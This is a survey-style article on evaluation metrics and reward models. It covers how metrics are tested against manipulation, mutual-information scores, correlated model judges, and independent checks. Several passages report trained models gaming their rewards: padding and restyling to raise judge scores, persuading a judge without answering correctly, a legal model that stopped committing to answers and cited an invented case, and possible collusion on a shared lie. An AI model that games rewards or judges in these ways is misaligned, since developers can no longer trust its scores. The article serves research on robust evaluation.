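Repeated testing on the same validation text can also fit a method to that text. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as one way that test information reaches a model. To guard against lucky results, OpenAI's contest for training small models requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Contestants must submit enough runs to show that such an improvement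 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

A stronger check is to test the changes on a larger model with a different metric, and autoresearch's changes passed such a check. According to freeCodeCamp, about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model produced about 20 changes that helped and could be combined. Karpathy applied the agent's changes to a 24-layer model, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Five identical runs averaged 0.2690 on the combined evaluations, well above GPT-2's 0.2565, so these gains were real, though individual steps in such a search may not be.

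Not every choice carries over to larger models. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha lists halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) among the changes that improved results in one session of five-minute runs. But nanochat trained faster when Karpathy doubled the batch size for a 26-layer model, because the old setting had suited a 12-layer one.

Researchers also can't use validation loss to choose between datasets if the validation text changes with them. When nanochat switched to a dataset called ClimbMix, its bits per byte fell from about 0.746 to 0.719, but Karpathy warns that the two figures aren't comparable. The evidence for ClimbMix was that models trained on it matched GPT-2 sooner. Karpathy had tried several other datasets the same way, and all of them made the results worse.

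METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed a similar public contest to train a small model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of these records were credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The contest's public record doesn't show how many attempts failed before each success.

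Prime Intellect, an AI company, released logs of about 10,000 runs by agents on a version of the contest, including the failures. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. One human idea from the contest, a method for updating a model's parameters called Muon, set an early record, and developers later used it to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

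## How to test a metric before training on it

Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces a metric's noise but does not remove systematic errors that training can exploit. Developers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. BLEURT's scores agreed well with human ratings, but a translation system still learned to get high BLEURT scores by producing hotel reviews.

High agreement can also hide large errors in a model's overall score, even without any optimisation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge grades a share r of a model's answers correctly, its estimate of the model's accuracy can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Suppose a judge grades 90 per cent of each model's answers correctly, and its only mistakes are accepting wrong answers from model A and rejecting right answers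 from model B. If A's true accuracy is 60 per cent and B's is 70, the judge will score A at 70 and B at 60, ranking the worse model higher. To rule out such a reversal between two models 2 points apart, the judge would need to grade more than 99 per cent of answers correctly.

### Three tests

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, propose putting a metric through three tests before anyone optimises it:

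- On ordinary answers, its scores should correlate with human ratings.
- Its score should fall when an answer loses content. The researchers deleted every other sentence, compressed answers to about a tenth of their length, reversed a review's verdict, or swapped in an answer to a different task.
- Its score should not rise when an answer changes without gaining content. The researchers added empty filler sentences, had a language model restyle the answer, or had it make every claim more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme.

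They used seven datasets: reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, two sets of peer-grading reviews, two sets of summaries and two sets of answers to questions. Every metric compared an answer with a reference text. Some changes made no sense for some datasets, which left 37 tests with content removed and 30 with none added. The correlations in the table are averages over the four datasets with numerical human ratings. GEM, TVD-MI and the new statement-level metric all estimate mutual information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about its reference.

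| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Failed to fall when content was lost (of 37) | Rose with no content added (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
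| ROUGE-L | 0.05 | – | – |
| BLEU | 0.04 | – | – |

The model judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. A developer who chose a reward using only the first column would pick GPT-5-mini, whose scores rose in 19 of the 30 tests where nothing had been added.

Across the four judges and seven datasets, restyling raised scores in 22 of 28 tests, while empty filler did so in 7. Making claims more hedged raised scores in all 20 tests, and making them more extreme did so in 19 of 20. Because these changes are opposites, the judges were probably responding to something they had in common, such as the polish of text rewritten by a language model. Xu and colleagues count any rise as a failure, but some of the rises may have been deserved, since tidying up a clumsy review makes it easier to use.

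They did not count failures for BLEU and ROUGE, but both metrics behaved erratically in the detailed results. In one set of peer-grading reviews, reversing the verdict raised BLEU by 0.63 standard deviations and ROUGE-L by 0.28, and adding filler raised them by 0.41 and 0.48. Hedging raised BLEU by 0.58 in that set and lowered it by 1.83 in the other set. Both metrics also correlated negatively with human ratings in the first set.

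The last two columns need to be read together. A metric passes a manipulation test if its score does not rise by a statistically significant amount, so a metric that produced random numbers would pass nearly all of these tests but fail nearly all the tests with content removed. TVD-MI's perfect record in the last column is less impressive because it missed 15 of 37 real losses of content, while the statement-level metric missed only three.

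All three misses involved the same change, which replaced the original answer with one that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited material, such as the opening of a news article. The judges often scored the new answers higher than the originals. On one set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher. But when the task was to answer a question, Haiku was given the question itself, and a capable model may have written a better answer than the original. Without human ratings of the new answers, it is hard to tell which metrics were wrong.

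### Looking for blind spots

Testing a metric with a list of changes reveals only the flaws that somebody thought to look for. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider search, which damaged human-written text in ways suggested by each metric's design and checked whether the score fell. For translation, the tests used one professional version as the system's output and another as the reference, so the undamaged text deserved a high score.

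UniEval scores summaries by asking a language model questions such as whether a summary is coherent. He and colleagues replaced every summary with a sentence that answered yes and called itself a really coherent, consistent and relevant summary. The average score rose from 0.864 for the real summaries to 0.905. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126, so even a crude metric would have detected the substitution.

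Perplexity had a similar weakness. Real paragraphs from Wikipedia had a perplexity of 25.6 under GPT-2, while random strings of the ten most common four-word phrases had a perplexity of 4.5 (lower is better). MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, fell by only 1.3 per cent when ten random tokens replaced the start of every text. With a different underlying network, it fell by 96 per cent. Neither weakness would show up in a correlation with human ratings unless some system in the comparison already produced text with these faults.

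Penalizing length can make a metric worse, even when the judge favors long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores in a well-known set of rated summaries, and that correcting for it made the best summaries harder to find. Testing with filler avoids confusing length with quality because filler adds only length.

A fixed list of tests won't cover everything a model tries during reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues recommend having an adversary search for changes that raise the score without adding information. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict, before training starts, which flaws in a model judge the trained model will discover.

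### Scoring shared information

The mutual-information metrics are designed to prevent whole classes of manipulation at once. They estimate how much more information an answer gives about its own reference than about an unrelated one, whereas a model judge estimates how good the answer is.

Let X be the answer and Y the reference. The statement-level metric uses a version of mutual information based on total variation, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

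I(X; Y) = ½ × Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|.

The sum runs over all possible pairs of texts. p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur for the same task, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if answers and references were unrelated.

Suppose the answer and the reference are each just a verdict on a paper, "accept" or "reject", that the two verdicts are equally common, and that answer and reference agree 80 per cent of the time. Each matching pair then has a probability of 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1, whereas all four pairs would have a probability of 0.25 if the verdicts were unrelated. The four differences are each 0.15, so I is half their sum, or 0.3. If the reviewer reverses a random quarter of the verdicts, agreement drops to 65 per cent and I to 0.15. If the reviewer always writes "accept", I is zero.

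These are cases of a general rule, the data-processing inequality. If σ is any way of changing the answer that uses no new information about the reference, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Padding, restyling and exaggeration are changes of this kind, so they cannot raise the true mutual information. However, some unhelpful changes can leave it the same. Reversing every verdict in the example would keep I at 0.3, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it.

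Nobody can compute I for real texts, because there are far too many possible pairs. The statement-level metric estimates it in four steps:

1. A language model splits the reference into separate statements.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides whether the answer supports each statement.
3. It does the same for statements from four references that belong to other tasks.
4. The score is the share of its own reference's statements that the answer supports, minus the average share for the unrelated references.

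Step 2 also deals with reversed verdicts, since a review that recommends rejection does not support the statement that the paper deserves acceptance.

### What a filler sentence earns

Here is an invented example with one unrelated reference. A reviewer writes, "The experiments use only one dataset." The reference review of the same paper makes four statements: the experiments use one dataset, the main proof has a gap, the comparisons are out of date, and the paper is clearly written. The reference review of an unrelated paper also makes four: the sample is too small, the survey questions are leading, the authors ignore earlier work, and the paper is clearly written.

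The reviewer then adds a sentence that would fit almost any paper, "The paper is clearly written and addresses an important problem", and later a specific one, "The main proof has a gap":

| Review | Own reference | Unrelated reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| With the generic praise | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| With the point about the proof as well | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |

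If the metric used only the reviewer's own reference, the generic praise would have doubled the score, from 0.25 to 0.50. Subtracting the unrelated share cancels that gain but still gives credit for the specific point. The gain cancels only on average. If this reference had praised the writing and the unrelated one hadn't, the praise would have raised the score by 0.25, but on another paper it would have lowered it by the same amount.

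Xu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 both inside this metric and as an ordinary judge. It gave higher scores in 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as a judge and in none of them inside the metric. Because the model was the same, the improvement came from the question and the way the metric used the replies.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The inequality applies to true mutual information, but a developer has only an estimate of it. Suppose the expected score is always within ε of the true value. A manipulation can then benefit from an error of ε in its favour on the changed answer and an error of ε against the original, so

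expected score after the change ≤ expected score before it + 2ε.

If ε is 0.02, padding or restyling can raise the expected score by at most 0.04. If ε is 0.3, the bound is 0.6, which is too large to be useful for scores like those in the example.

The bound depends on the value of ε for the strangest text that a manipulation can produce. Xu and colleagues warn that this error may be large, because the language model that makes the decisions has to handle text unlike its training data. An ε measured on ordinary answers would therefore be a poor guide to what happens after heavy optimisation.

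The subtraction gives the statement-level metric some extra protection. Xu and colleagues show that its expected score can't exceed the true mutual information, however bad the model's decisions are. If a universal answer like the hotel review led the model to mark every statement as supported, it would score 1 − 1 = 0. But the metric can still underrate a good answer, for instance when the model misses a clumsily worded point. Rewording that point may raise the score without adding information.

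Something similar may have happened with GEM, which measures how much an answer raises the probability that a language model assigns to the reference. GEM scores for the conference reviews rose after a model restyled and reorganised them, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the new order made the reviews easier to match with the reference. The scores rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

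A more serious gap is that a text can carry information about the reference without being useful. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), who introduced TVD-MI in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, concede that their guarantee can fail if a system adds useless overlap between the texts. TVD-MI is computed by asking a language model whether two texts have the same source. A review that merely repeated the paper's title and abstract would make that question easy to answer, but the review would be worthless. In their tests, TVD-MI still performed fairly well under attack. It scored a pair of faithful texts above a pair with a faulty one 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 67 per cent for model judges, where chance would give 50.

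Xu and colleagues did not train a model on any of these metrics. The closest evidence comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who used a related score as a training signal in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and an answer earns

log P(another model's answer | this answer) − log P(another model's answer),

where a separate model supplies the probabilities. The idea is that a true and informative answer helps to predict what others will write. The researchers first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers that this score had ranked. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model supplying the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters to rank the answers worked less well.

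The training repaired a damaged model, which is encouraging, but it barely changed an undamaged Llama, so it hasn't been shown to improve a model that didn't need repair. The method also depends on the other answers being mostly honest. If every model told the same lie, each model's answer would predict the others very well, and Qiu and colleagues say such collusion needs further research.

### Why rewards and reporting metrics should stay apart

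Researchers who study rewards could have learned much of this from earlier work on metrics. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two groups study the same problem and rarely read each other's work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in the titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10 per cent of citations were to the other field, while almost 40 per cent of citations in papers on reward models were to other work on rewards. Keywords are a rough way to sort papers, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

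To show what this costs, Gehrmann took a test of reward models in which the task is to pick the translation that people preferred. Its creators had concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tried the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters:

| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
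| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric clearly won for translation into Chinese and roughly tied for first for translation into German, but it lost for translation into English from both languages. These results show that the original comparison lacked a strong competitor that needs very little compute, though not that the small metric is a better reward model overall. In a second experiment, a metric trained to judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at that task.

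Gehrmann recommends that researchers working on reward models and evaluation metrics share methods, data and ways of testing, but that developers not use the same metric for both training and evaluation, which would risk metric interference. Gehrmann also cites evidence that a reward model's performance on its worst categories predicts training results better than its average performance does.

### A separate metric that failed too

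Sahoo and Shenk (2026) had a separate metric, but it did not help them. In *Better Call Reward*, they trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately superficial reward. It put the number of citations, number of legal terms and answer length on a common scale, then added them with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent.

The share of the model's responses that ended with a proper "yes" or "no" fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so the model wrote longer responses that were often cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the fall came from this cut-off and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They also trained only one model and did so only once.

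For monitoring, they had designed a score from 0 to 1 for how lawyerly a response looked. It played no part in training, but it used the same three features as the reward, and in practice length dominated it. Here is what they saw in the first tenth of training, with accuracy measured on 84 questions:

| Training step | Reward | Lawyerliness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 50.0% |
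| 30 | −0.34 | 0.92 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 0.94 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, nearly every response scored about 0.99, whether right or wrong, so the score could no longer be used to tell responses apart. The rising score showed only that the reward was working as designed. By step 45 of 476, the problem was already visible in accuracy, which depended on something the reward ignored.

A check on the citations did no better. It tested whether a case name had the right form, and all 12 names the researchers extracted after training passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Looking the names up in a database of real cases would have been more independent, because a model can't change the database by writing differently.

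Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitoring metric has to be structurally independent of the reward. Their experiment supports Gehrmann's advice to keep the two separate, but it shows that a different name and formula aren't enough to make a metric independent.

### What makes a second metric independent

A second metric is useful if its errors don't coincide with those of the reward on the outputs that training produces. Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine model judges made mistakes on the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of them, when independent judges would almost never have been. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

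n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. With c at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 for a panel of 21, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Adding more judges of the same kind can't fix this, because the formula never exceeds 1/c. With the average correlation of 0.36 in that panel, a thousand judges would still be worth fewer than three.

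The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models were trained on school mathematics using a judge without an answer key, and they often learned to persuade the judge without getting more answers right. When a small Qwen judge read the proposed answer first, it accepted over 60 per cent of the wrong answers in the resulting outputs. The same judge accepted 1 per cent or less of them when it had to solve the problem before seeing the proposed answer, because the answer could no longer influence its solution.

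Two metrics can also share a fault because they use the same criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel worked from the same rubrics as their judges, it could reveal that a judge had applied a rubric carelessly, but not that the rubric lacked a criterion.

The safest second metric is an exact checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained for 150 steps on a deliberately weakened checker. The weakened checker scored the final model at 0.940, but an exact checker showed that its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact checker instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

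### What independence costs

Most tasks have no exact check, so an independent test usually requires paying experts to grade answers. A developer can save some money by having a model judge grade every answer and experts grade only a sample. For example, the judge might pass 80 per cent of all answers and 82 per cent of the sample, while the experts pass only 70 per cent of the sample. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 80 per cent gives an estimate of 68 per cent for the share of all answers the experts would pass.

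Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this can save. With unlimited free grades from the judge and the best possible correction, the expert grades are worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. They proved that when grades are simply right or wrong and the judge is no better at the task than the model it is grading, this factor can't exceed 2. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true figure is near 50 per cent, that takes about 1,070 expert grades without a judge, and at least about 535 with one. In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The newest models, which developers most want to evaluate, therefore offer the smallest savings.

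Mutual-information metrics need less expert labour but more computing. Qiu and colleagues estimate that comparing two models on 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, while grading one model with an ordinary judge takes 10 to 30.

A developer who compares 20 checkpoints on the independent metric and releases the highest scorer has used that metric for selection, so the winner's score will be too high for the same reason as in best-of-n sampling. An unbiased final score then requires questions and expert grades that were not used to choose the checkpoint.
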